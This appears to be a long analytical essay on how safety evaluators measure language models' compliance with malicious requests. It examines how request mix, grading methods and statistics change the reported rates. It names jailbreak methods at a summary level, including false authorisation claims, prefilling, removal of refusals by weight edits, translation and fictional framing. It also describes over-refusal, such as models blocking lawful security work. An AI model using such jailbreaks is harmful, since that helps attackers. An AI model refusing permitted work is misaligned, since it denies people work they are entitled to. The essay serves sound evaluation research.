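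Anthropic tried each variant 50 times, so 64 percent means 32 successes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 50 to 76 percent. The 50 runs seem to be repeated attempts at the same simulated attack. If so, they measure how often the model complied in that situation, whereas Cisco's 50 requests covered many kinds of harm. A high rate in Anthropic's test doesn't show that GLM-5.3 would help with harassment or chemical weapons.

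Vonk also reports that GLM-5.3, as released, refused over 90 percent of clearly harmful requests, but only 2 to 12 percent after Anthropic had removed its refusals. If every response other than a refusal counts as compliance, the malicious-request rate rose from under 10 percent to between 88 and 98 percent.

Two evaluators could therefore accurately report very different rates for the unaltered GLM-5.3. One could report that it complies with fewer than 10 percent of clearly harmful requests, and the other that it joins a simulated attack 64 percent of the time. At least part of this difference comes from the false claim of authorisation, which makes an openly malicious task look like lawful security work.

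Vonk points out that Anthropic competes with Z.ai and doesn't release its own weights, so it benefits commercially from the argument that closed models are safer, although its concern may also be genuine. Fasano and colleagues write that these attacks "did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models", but Vonk explains that only the claim of authorisation could be tried on Claude through Anthropic's interface. The interface doesn't allow prefilling, and customers can't alter the weights because they don't have access to them. These restrictions protect against misuse, perhaps better than training would, but they also mean that the comparison doesn't show whether Claude's refusal training would have withstood prefilling or changes to the weights.

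Two evaluators can report very different percentages even when they use the same tasks. On ExploitBench, Anthropic counted 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts by GLM-5.3, or 12 percent, while CAISI reported 61 percent. Vonk attributes the difference to CAISI giving partial credit and taking the best of three attempts. A malicious-request rate could vary for the same reasons.

### What a request set contains

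When a request set mixes several kinds of request, the overall rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = (share of first kind × rate on first kind) + (share of second kind × rate on second kind) + …

The overall rate depends on how the model responds to each kind of request and on the mix of requests, which the evaluator chooses. The most obvious way to change the mix is to choose different topics. Companies often protect biology more heavily than other subjects, so adding biology questions will tend to lower a well-defended model's rate. CAISI's 30 cyber requests and FAR.AI's mixture of weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism would probably give different rates even if the same team ran both tests with the same attack.

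Severity varies even more within HarmBench, where a request to reproduce copyrighted text counts as much as one about chemical weapons. Suppose a quarter of a request set concerns copyright. A model that supplies all the copyrighted text and refuses everything else has a rate of 25 percent, the same as a model that refuses every copyright request but helps with a third of the others, including some about weapons. Most people would prefer the first model.

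Duplicate requests can accidentally distort the rate. Suppose an evaluator writes 50 requests, ten of which are rewordings of the same one, and the model complies with those ten and nothing else. The rate is 20 percent. With only one version of the repeated request, it would have been 1 of 41, or about 2 percent. Rewordings are useful for checking whether a refusal depends on particular words, but evaluators should group them before calculating the rate. Counting them separately also makes the set seem larger and the rate more precise than they are.

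The language of the requests also affects the rate. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (2026), a study of several leading models, found that their safety depends on the language, on whether the input is text or images, and on the method of evaluation. A company whose customers mostly write in Hindi should be cautious about relying on a rate measured in English.

Public request sets such as HarmBench let other researchers repeat a test and dispute individual requests. Developers can also train on them, so a low rate on a public set is less convincing than a low rate on a secret set like CAISI's. A high rate on a public set is easier to interpret. DeepSeek could have downloaded HarmBench and trained R1 to refuse all 400 behaviours, so unfamiliar requests can't explain R1's complete failure.

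### How the mix can reverse a ranking

The balance between openly malicious and dual-use requests can change which of two models looks safer. If model A refuses more openly malicious requests than model B but fewer requests whose purpose is unclear, A can look safer when most of the requests are openly malicious, and B when most are dual-use.

| | Rate on openly malicious requests | Rate on dual-use requests | Overall rate, 80% openly malicious | Overall rate, 20% openly malicious |
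|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Model B | 20% | 50% | 26% | 44% |

When 80 percent of the requests are openly malicious, A's rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 percent and B's is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26 percent. When 20 percent are openly malicious, A's rate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 50 percent and B's is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 44 percent. A looks safer in the first test and B in the second, although neither model has changed and neither evaluator has made a mistake. When the set is evenly divided, both models have a rate of 35 percent.

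The right mix depends on the purpose. A company worried about customers who openly ask for malware has reason to prefer A. An evaluator worried about capable criminals, who are likely to hide their intentions, might give more weight to the dual-use requests. But B's lower rate on those requests may also mean that it refuses more security professionals, so B isn't clearly the better model even for that evaluator.

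The ranking can reverse in this way only if each model has the lower rate on one kind of request. A model with lower rates on both kinds would have the lower overall rate with any mix, provided that both models received the same mix. This no longer holds when different evaluators test the two models with different mixes. Suppose model C complies with 10 percent of openly malicious requests and 50 percent of dual-use requests, and model D with 20 and 60 percent. If one evaluator tests C with 20 percent openly malicious requests and the rest dual-use, C's overall rate is 42 percent. If another tests D with 80 percent openly malicious requests, D's is only 28 percent. Anyone comparing the two published rates would choose D, although C complies less often with both kinds of request.

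Rankings of real models change with the test as well. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading closed models with single messages and with longer conversations. The combined results ranked the models differently from either kind of test alone. They conclude that a single-message attack success rate may not be enough to base safety decisions on. Their tests varied the form of the attack rather than the balance of requests, but a buyer who had seen only one of the rankings would have faced the same problem.

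### Scoring the request and the response separately

An evaluator can reduce this problem by recording what each user asked for as well as what the model did. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how this is done at Scale AI, which tests models for developers, businesses and public bodies. The company's graders score the request from the prompt alone before they read the response, because a dangerous answer can make an ambiguous question look malicious, while a harmless one can hide malicious intent.

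The graders then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. After a mere explanation, the user's remaining work includes programming the tool and choosing a victim, whereas someone given working code only has to aim it. The two scores together determine how serious the failure is. Scale rates a working scanner written by the model as a medium-level finding if the user asked to check their own code, and as a critical finding if the user named a target.

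A user's stated role is harder to score. If a request begins with a claim to be a penetration tester (someone paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses), Scale judges it by what it asks for, so an attacker can't change the score by lying. But real penetration testers make the same claim, and a grader with only the prompt can't distinguish them from attackers. So even a careful scoring system leaves some disagreement about which requests were malicious.

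In September 2026 Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written, single-message cyber misuse prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An open-weight model did worst, producing violations on 44 percent of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 percent, and the best two were under 1 percent.

These figures come from an AI judge's verdicts, not from the two separate scores. The judge marked a response as a violation if it was both offensive in orientation and specific enough to act on. Readers can't tell from a 44 percent rate alone whether the model mostly helped users who announced a target or users whose requests a defender might also have sent. The prompts also included tactics to get the model to cooperate, so the figure isn't a rate for plain requests like FAR.AI's.

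Oathout and colleagues write in summary that open-weight models "answer much of what frontier models refuse". The 44 percent doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it is the rate for the worst-performing model, and GLM-5.2's refusals in CAISI's test show that open-weight models can differ. The gap is still hard to dismiss, because all six models were given the same 1,849 prompts, and with that many, chance can't plausibly explain a difference between 44 percent and less than 16.

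### Low rates from refusing too much

A model that refuses every request has a malicious-request rate of zero but is useless. A low rate can therefore reflect either good judgement about harmful requests or a tendency to refuse anything that looks risky, and a set containing only malicious requests can't distinguish between the two. If the set also includes dual-use requests, it may even reward over-refusal, because refusing a lawful user also lowers the rate.

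In SaferAI's test, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing. Opus 4.7's refusals would be a success if criminals sent such tasks, but they would also stop a security team from using the model to find flaws in its own software.

This problem is unusually serious in cybersecurity. Oathout and colleagues argue that in most dangerous subjects, most people who ask for harmful detail shouldn't have it, so a model can refuse by default without doing much damage. But most people who ask AI models for security help are developers, students and defenders. Anthropic makes a similar point about its model Fable 5, saying it wants defenders to be able to scan their code with its models.

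Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 security requests are malicious. A strict model refuses 95 percent of the malicious requests (95) and 30 percent of the lawful ones (2,970). A more discerning model refuses 90 percent of the malicious requests (90) and 2 percent of the lawful ones (198). The strict model's malicious-request rate is 5 percent and the other's is 10 percent. A buyer who saw only those rates would choose the strict model, which refuses 2,772 more lawful requests to stop five more malicious ones.

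That could still be the right choice if each of those five requests might lead to an attack on a hospital, but a poor one if they were for information that any textbook contains. Oathout and colleagues add that refusing to explain the workings of a port scanner (a program that finds the open entry points on a network) protects no one, since an attacker will turn to a more permissive model. This argument is convincing for common tools but weaker for difficult exploits, which the permissive model may not be able to build.

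Evaluators can detect over-refusal by testing lawful requests alongside malicious ones. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark mentioned by Wu and colleagues, pairs harmful requests with harmless ones. Scale writes four versions of a request on each topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model that answers all four is too permissive, and one that refuses all four is probably reacting to the topic regardless of what the user wants to do.

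## Grading: how the definition of compliance changes the rate

The rate depends on the grader, even when the requests and responses are the same. The grader may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, an AI model with written instructions, or a person. Each type has a slightly different definition of compliance and its own typical errors.

### Refusal phrases

The simplest grader is a program that searches a response for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts the response as compliance if it finds none. This takes little compute and is easy to repeat exactly, but it detects only refusals in the expected words, so nonsense, a change of subject and an unusually worded refusal all count as compliance. The program can also count a full answer as a refusal if it opens with an apology.

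In 2024, many papers on jailbreaks reported success rates near 100 percent. Another had reported 43 percent against OpenAI's GPT-4 using only translation of the requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce that result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They paid five people to label 1,361 responses from four models on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and ran nine automated graders on the same responses. One of the graders, phrase matching, scored responses 0.48 higher on average than the people did.

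Phrase matching also ranked the jailbreaks badly. The correlation between its ranking and the human one was −0.39, so people tended to give lower ranks to the jailbreaks it ranked higher.

The main reason is that jailbreaks often make the model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues sent jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model that has no safety training and would have answered the requests without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at getting other models to respond tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The same jailbreaks lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. The study shows that phrase matching exaggerates the success of most jailbreaks. A few did obtain useful answers, however, and an attacker who could pick the best of 37 jailbreaks for each request nearly always got a top-scoring answer.

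### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort responses into harmful and harmless. It counts a response as compliance if the response resembles the harmful examples, so its errors are typically on responses written in an unfamiliar style.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four such classifiers on 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses. The best missed one harmful response and the worst missed 25. The classifiers wrongly flagged between 10 and 22 percent of the harmless responses.

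An AI model then rewrote the responses in other styles while keeping their meaning, and a human annotator agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. When the responses read like stories, HarmBench's classifier missed 18 harmful ones, up from 6. A model that tends to answer in stories could therefore get a lower rate than one that gives the same help in a list. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four classifiers on the original responses, missed all 50 harmful answers when they were surrounded by harmless text.

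### AI models with a rubric

An evaluator can also give a general-purpose AI model a rubric, or written marking scheme. The StrongREJECT rubric asks whether the response refuses the request, how specific it is and how convincing it is. After rescaling the last two marks to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is marked 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and every refusal gets an overall score of zero. A response marked 0.75 for specificity and 0.25 for convincingness scores 0.5, the average of the two. To turn these scores into a rate, the evaluator has to choose a cutoff, which determines whether a response like this one counts as compliance. CAISI's keyword scoring and Scale AI's separate scores for request and response also record more than whether the model refused.

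In the 2024 comparison, the rubric's scores were only 0.012 higher than the human ones on average. Its typical weakness is that an AI model may give a high score to a fluent, convincing answer that is wrong. Scores also depend on which AI model does the grading. In *PandaGuard* (2025), Llama and Qwen graded identical responses with the same instructions, but one was stricter than the other.

### People

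Evaluators usually check automated graders against human judgement, but the human judges need a definition of compliance too. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers judged whether the model had tried to comply, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it wouldn't run. The experts GAO consulted about its attack plans judged whether the plans would work, so they would presumably have dismissed the broken code.

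Human graders are also inconsistent in borderline cases. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators in a joint test by the international network of institutes sometimes changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again. Canada's annotators judged Cantonese responses by Canadian law and customs, although the translators had written the prompts for Hong Kong, and some prompts no longer tested malicious use. Almost anyone can recognise a refusal, but spotting a mistake in a chemical recipe takes expertise that few people have.

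### The same test under different graders

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares three automated graders on eight attacks. Each attack was tried 150 times, with 50 requests to each of three small open-weight models.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | AI model with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Science-fiction scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
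| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to the first two graders and the least successful according to the third. Of 50 translated responses examined from one model, 31 just translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. This explains much of the difference between the graders.

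The classifier counted far more of the translations as successes than the rubric did, but none of the science-fiction responses, so it was not consistently stricter or more lenient. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because several attacks produced more than one answer per request and the graders did not all choose the same one. Nobody had independently checked the rubric grader's accuracy in this setting, so its figures aren't necessarily right. But in the study's test of repeated plain requests, an informal reading of the answers found harmful help on about 42 percent of requests, which is much closer to the rubric's 50 percent than to the classifier's 80.

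Changing the grader can also reverse which of two models appears safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that, when graded by a fixed rule, succeeded 24 percent of the time against Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT graded it, the rates were 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet.

Such reversals seem to be less common when the models differ widely. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares phrase matching with an AI grader across 79 models and nearly 39,000 verdicts. Phrase matching gave higher rates, but the two methods ranked the models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.87. A different grader therefore probably would not have moved DeepSeek's R1-0528, at 94 percent, below the US models, at 8 percent. The exact figures are less certain, as is the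 order of two models a few points apart.

Two good AI graders can also produce similar rates. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labeled about 13 percent of roughly 3,150 responses unsafe, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled about 15 percent unsafe. In a separate check of 300 responses, people labeled 136 unsafe and GPT-4o labeled 150 unsafe.

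Similar totals don't prove that graders agree about individual responses, though. GPT-4o could have reached 150 by missing 26 of the 136 unsafe responses and wrongly flagging 40 others, and such errors may not cancel out in another test. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compares verdicts response by response and finds only moderate correlation between AI graders.

### The institutes' joint tests

Singapore's AI safety institute led the multilingual exercise, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. An AI model graded the responses as acceptable or unacceptable, and the participating institutes had people grade them too.

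The AI grader and the annotators disagreed on 18.9 percent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, including Kiswahili, they disagreed on no more than 5 percent. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers mostly train and check grading models on English. That can't be the whole explanation, since there was little disagreement in Kiswahili.

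These error rates are large compared with the rates the institutes were measuring. Across the languages, people judged about 15 percent of one model's responses unacceptable and about 26 percent of the other's. If a grader wrongly cleared half of the unacceptable responses, the reported rate would be halved.

The AI grader and human annotators disagreed most often about responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway. For instance, one user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted the response because it was factual and carried a warning, while the human annotator thought it encouraged the test.

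A second exercise tested AI agents on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23 to 41 percent. UK AISI gives averages of about 23 and 28 percent. Some tasks were harmless or involved hijacking, so these aren't error rates for malicious requests alone.

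An agent's work is harder to grade than a chat response because the agent may do only part of what the user asked. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Human graders failed them for partial compliance, but AI graders sometimes passed them because the task was unfinished. In one case, a grader recognised that the agent had started the task but still recorded an outright refusal.

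The AI graders were more lenient than people in most languages, but in Mandarin both were stricter than people. Correcting the Mandarin results for the usual leniency would therefore have made them less accurate.

### The UK fraud evaluation

UK AISI asked how useful compliant answers would be to a criminal. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. Police and policy experts helped design the scenarios and the marking scheme. Each conversation had 12 fixed prompts, two for each of six stages of a fraud, from planning to reaching more victims. In some conversations the prompts stated the criminal purpose, and in others they requested the same information under an innocent pretext.

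An AI grader scored every response from 1 to 6 on two scales. Actionability measures whether the response contains material a criminal could use. Information access measures whether it gathers information better than an ordinary web search would. On both scales, 1 is a refusal and 2 is generic material. In the headline result, 88.5 percent of responses scored 1 or 2 for actionability and 67.5 percent did for information access.

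The institute did not turn these marks into a compliance rate, but they show how much one would depend on the definition.

| Lowest mark counted as compliance | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 3: a draft that needs more work, or information organised better than manual research | 11.5% | 32.5% |
| 4: material ready to use, or detailed guidance with troubleshooting | 5.6% | 7.5% |

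The same responses give four rates, from 5.6 to 32.5 percent, and an evaluator could defend any of them. Counting every response except refusals would give even higher rates, because it would include the generic answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* treats generic answers as no riskier than a basic internet search. That is sensible for estimating harm, but a company that wants its chatbot to refuse every openly criminal request might count generic answers as failures.

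The four figures combine openly criminal prompts with innocent-sounding ones, so none of them is a malicious-request rate. The two kinds of prompt received very different marks. For identity theft, the average mark for information access was 2.39 under an innocent pretext and 1.25 when the user admitted to a crime.

Which model was worst also depends on the mark used. Under the innocent pretext, a version of Llama 3.1 with its safeguards removed had the highest predicted mark for actionability, at 3.26, but Mistral Medium had the highest for information access, at 3.11. The Llama model apparently wrote more usable material while Mistral Medium collected information better, a difference that a single rate would have hidden.

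Mai and colleagues chose their grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its marks with those of human experts. Its agreement with the experts was 0.72 for actionability, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.85 between the experts themselves. For information access it was 0.79, about the same as the experts' 0.76. The experts estimated what a web search would find, and nobody ran the searches, so the baseline is the weaker part of the information-access measure.

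### How grader error changes a rate

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of compliant responses that it correctly counts as compliant. Specificity is the share of non-compliant responses that it correctly clears. The rate it reports is:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first part is the compliant responses it catches, and the second is the refusals it wrongly counts as compliance.

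Suppose a grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent. If a model actually complies with 2 percent of requests, the grader reports 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 98 = 11.6 percent. If another complies with 94 percent, it reports 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 6 = 85.2 percent. The second model complies 47 times as often as the first but appears to comply only about 7 times as often. Most of the distortion in this ratio comes from the safer model, because it refuses nearly every request and the grader counts 10 percent of those refusals as compliance.

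The formula also limits how inaccurate CAISI's 2025 grader could have been. If a grader is more likely to flag a compliant response than a non-compliant one, its observed rate can't be lower than 1 − specificity or higher than its sensitivity. CAISI reported 8 percent for the US models, so its grader must have correctly classified at least 92 percent of their non-compliant responses. CAISI reported 94 percent for R1-0528, so the grader must have flagged at least 94 percent of that model's compliant responses. The grader was evidently quite accurate by its own definition of compliance, but the remaining error could still change the comparison. If sensitivity and specificity were both 95 percent, the true rates would be about 99 and 3 percent, and their ratio would be about 30 instead of 12.

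### Correcting a rate by hand

An evaluator who knows the grader's errors can reverse the formula:

true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the safer model above, this gives (11.6 − 10) ÷ 80, or 2 percent. To find the two error rates, people have to label a random sample of responses without seeing the automated verdicts. A small sample isn't enough to estimate a low rate precisely. If people label 50 responses as refusals and the grader cleared 45 of them, the grader's specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 percent. The model's true rate could then be anything from zero to about 9 percent.

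Checking the flagged and cleared responses separately is often more efficient. Suppose the safer model gave 1,000 responses and the grader flagged 116. People read all 116 and find 18 that really comply. They then read 200 of the 884 cleared responses and find none that do. Probably no more than 1.5 percent of the cleared responses, or about 13, comply, so the true rate lies between 1.8 and about 3.1 percent. This takes 316 readings instead of 1,000.

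*A Coin Flip for Safety* applies half of this method. Labellers read 6,642 responses that a version of the StrongREJECT grader had flagged as harmful, and agreed with the grader on only 1,437 of them (22 percent). They didn't read the responses the grader had cleared, so the corrected rates account for false alarms but not for harmful responses the grader missed.

That result is compatible with the grader's good marks in 2024, because even a fairly accurate grader can produce mostly false alarms when real successes are rare. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 50 succeed. A grader that catches 90 percent of successes and wrongly flags 2 percent of failures would flag 45 successes and 199 failures, so only 18 percent of its flags would be right. One attack in the study tried each request up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, its success rate was the highest of all the attacks before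 correction and the lowest afterwards.

Four other graders did little better than chance on a selection of the flagged responses, half of them harmful and half harmless. The title's "coin flip" refers to this result, but it understates how well graders do in general, because the selection left out the plain refusals that the first grader had already cleared. Having several graders vote would not have solved the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

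The correction also fails if the evaluator applies one pair of error rates to every model when the grader's accuracy differs between them. Suppose model A complies with 15 percent of requests and refuses the rest bluntly, so the grader correctly labels 99 percent of its refusals. Model B complies with 10 percent but explains its refusals at length, and the grader correctly labels only 85 percent of them. If the grader's sensitivity is 90 percent for both models, A's reported rate is about 14 percent, while B's is 22.5 percent because the grader mislabels more of its refusals as compliance.

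To catch this, people need to label separate samples of each model's responses with and without the jailbreak, since a jailbreak can change the style of the answers. In a small test, they can grade every response. Thirty requests to seven models, each sent once plainly and once in a jailbreak, produce 420 responses, which a few specialists could read within days.

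## When two rates can be compared

Even with perfect grading, two malicious-request rates may not measure the same thing. One tester may send each request once, while another sends it 50 times and counts it as a success if any attempt succeeds.

A reader can compare two rates if both estimate the same quantity and the measurement errs in the same way for both systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by researchers at Microsoft, calls the first condition conceptual coherence. Its second condition, measurement validity, is a little stricter than the one given here because it requires each rate to be accurate. Accuracy matters for measuring the size of the gap between two models, but equal errors are usually enough to tell which model complies more often, since a grader that makes the same mistakes equally often on both will shrink the gap without reversing it.

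### The same quantity

The Microsoft researchers compare jailbreak tests with medical trials. Suppose 65 percent of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40 percent on the old one. With enough patients, a doctor could conclude that people live longer on the new treatment. If the 65 percent had been measured after two years instead of three, the comparison would be worthless no matter how many patients took part.

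The quantity a jailbreak test measures depends on what counts as success, which requests the test is meant to represent, the conditions, such as the attacker's access and number of attempts, and how the tester turns several attempts into one verdict per request. The paper's main example is a study of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2, with success rates of 89 and 31 percent. The first attack only varied the settings that control how random the model's answers are. It took eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and picked the one that looked most harmful. The second attack took one answer per request. If each answer had only a 1 percent chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful about 98 percent of the time. The 58-point gap therefore doesn't show that the first attack is better.

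The researchers also tested repeated requests without a jailbreak. They took 160 plain requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2, at a setting that makes answers unusually varied. For 83 percent of the requests, the grader counted at least one answer as harmful. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak had scored 88 percent on Llama 2 with about as many attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60 percent. The graders weren't identical, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that many of the jailbreaks did no better than repeating the plain request.

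The original comparison hid this by comparing its jailbreaks with a plain-request rate of 31 percent, measured with one answer per request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends giving plain requests the same number of attempts as the attack. If a tester tries 30 jailbreaks and counts a request as a success when any of them works, the tester should also send the plain request 30 times.

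Both rates must also concern malicious requests, and some of the 160 requests were not malicious. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were about political activities, and the researchers judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of them, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for the other seven. With such requests included, a model that answers ordinary questions can look less safe than one whose developer has trained it to avoid sex and politics.

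### Errors that affect both systems alike

A grader can make different errors on two models even when its overall accuracy on both is the same. In a hypothetical example from the Microsoft paper, two models each comply with half of the requests, and the grader correctly judges 80 percent of each model's responses. But it reports a rate of 46 percent for one model and 60 percent for the other, because it flags more of the second model's answers, both harmful and harmless. Among real models, two graders frequently misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

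Two rates from the same test are not always comparable. If a developer trains a new version of its model on the test questions, the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. Different tests can sometimes measure the same thing. The Microsoft researchers give the example of toxic speech in Canada, where an evaluator needs one definition for the whole country but different test material in English and French. Likewise, a fraud test in several languages might need a different scam in each language to keep the requests equally serious.

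### How far the criticism reaches

Most of the paper's examples compare attacks, whereas government evaluations mainly compare models, and rankings of models may be more stable. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found that changing the grader reversed the order of attacks but not the overall order of its three models. Under all three graders, Vicuna was the most vulnerable on average across eight attacks, followed by Qwen3 and then Llama 2. Vicuna's rate ranged from 28 to 87 percent depending on the grader, so the order was much more reliable than the rates. This is modest evidence, though, because it comes from only three small models.

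The industry consortium MLCommons accepts that attack success rates have important limitations but still uses them in its own test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defends them as widely used, easy to interpret and suitable for comparison with earlier work. The last reason is weak because earlier rates often measured different quantities. But MLCommons does pair each rate under attack with the rate for the same requests sent without an attack, which is an improvement.

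Governments have no agreed rule for comparing two malicious-request rates. A best-practice document from the institutes' international network, NAAIMES (2026), excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results.

### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to official US guidance. It distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the exact questions in a test) from "generalized accuracy" (performance on all similar questions). It recommends that evaluators choose one, adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose the model's assumptions. The report deals with right and wrong answers, but anyone who publishes a malicious-request rate faces the same choice.

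Suppose a model complies with 2 of 30 requests. On those 30 requests its rate is 6.7 percent, and the only uncertainty is whether it would respond the same way again. To say anything about similar requests, the tester has to treat the 30 as a sample. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of chance in jailbreak results, uses the Wilson interval, which remains valid for rates near 0 or 100 percent:

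(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of requests, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 2 of 30 requests, the interval runs from about 2 to 21 percent. The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives −2 to 16 percent, which includes impossible negative rates.

Even the wide interval is valid only if the 30 requests are like a random draw from the larger population. CAISI's staff wrote the 30 cyber requests, so no interval can account for kinds of request they didn't think of.

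Sending the same requests many times doesn't solve the problem. If the model always complies with two requests and always refuses the other 28, sending each one 100 times gives 200 compliant answers out of 3,000. A tester who treated these as 3,000 independent results would get an interval of 5.8 to 7.6 percent, but would still have tested only 30 requests. *The Great Pretender* has a milder version of this problem, because it counts five runs of each of 1,000 prompts as 5,000 results. If all five runs of each prompt gave the same result, an interval meant to apply to similar prompts as well would have to be about 2.2 times as wide. *PACE* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, handles this better by grouping attacks on the same task when it estimates uncertainty.

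Keller and colleagues demonstrate the use of a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty, and treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool. For malicious requests, difficulty would mean how hard it is to get an answer. They applied the method to 22 AI models on three standard tests and estimated generalized accuracy more precisely than simpler methods, but it requires more assumptions. The method can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, a distinction that matters when an attacker can repeat a request.

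According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could therefore have little reason to expect the model that did better on the test to do better on other requests.

CAISI helped produce the report, but its assessment of GLM-5.2 five months later only partly follows the report's advice. The assessment describes a related statistical model for its capability charts but none for its malicious-request test.

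### The luckiest of 30 jailbreaks

For each model in that test, CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreak that scores best out of many tends to be lucky as well as effective. Suppose each jailbreak has a true success rate of 10 percent and the tester tries all 30 on the same 30 requests. A typical jailbreak succeeds on three requests. Each one has about a 7 percent chance of succeeding on six or more, but the chance that at least one of the 30 does so is about 90 percent.

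If the results are independent and *F*(*k*) is the chance that a jailbreak succeeds on at most *k* requests, the best jailbreak succeeds on this many requests on average:

(1 − *F*(0)³⁰) + (1 − *F*(1)³⁰) + … + (1 − *F*(29)³⁰) ≈ 6.7

That is 22 percent of the 30 requests, more than twice the 10 percent true rate of every jailbreak on the list. If the tester tried the winner on 30 new requests, it would average 10 percent.

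Real jailbreaks often succeed on the same easy requests, which reduces the exaggeration. If one jailbreak is much stronger than the rest, there is hardly any exaggeration, so the effect can differ between models. Suppose each of the 30 jailbreaks works on model A 10 percent of the time, while one works on model B 22 percent of the time and the others never do. In the test, the highest-scoring jailbreak's rate will average about 22 percent for both models. On new requests, that jailbreak's rate falls to 10 percent for A and stays at 22 percent for B.

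Testers can avoid this by choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and measuring its success on another, as CAISI does in its hijacking test. Splitting a set of only 30 requests in half would make the estimate less precise. If a model complied with 1 of the remaining 15, the interval would be about 1 to 30 percent, so it would be better to write more requests.

An attacker can also try every jailbreak. If each of the 30 works on 10 percent of requests, independently of the others, at least one will work on 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent, of requests. For model A, then, the rate is 10 percent for a typical jailbreak, 22 percent for the one that scored highest by chance, and 96 percent for an attacker who tries them all.

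### The same attack or the best attack

CAISI seems to have used the same jailbreak on every model in 2025, but in 2026 it chose the best one for each model. Testers can defend either choice as fair.

Using the same attack on every model is simple and easy to repeat. The tester doesn't select the most successful attack, so luck can't inflate the rate that way, and nobody can accuse the tester of working harder to break one company's model than another's. But the choice of attack may decide which model looks worse. The figures below are from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, which used 50 requests per model and an AI grader with a rubric.

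| Attack | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction scenario | 30% | 50% | 32% |
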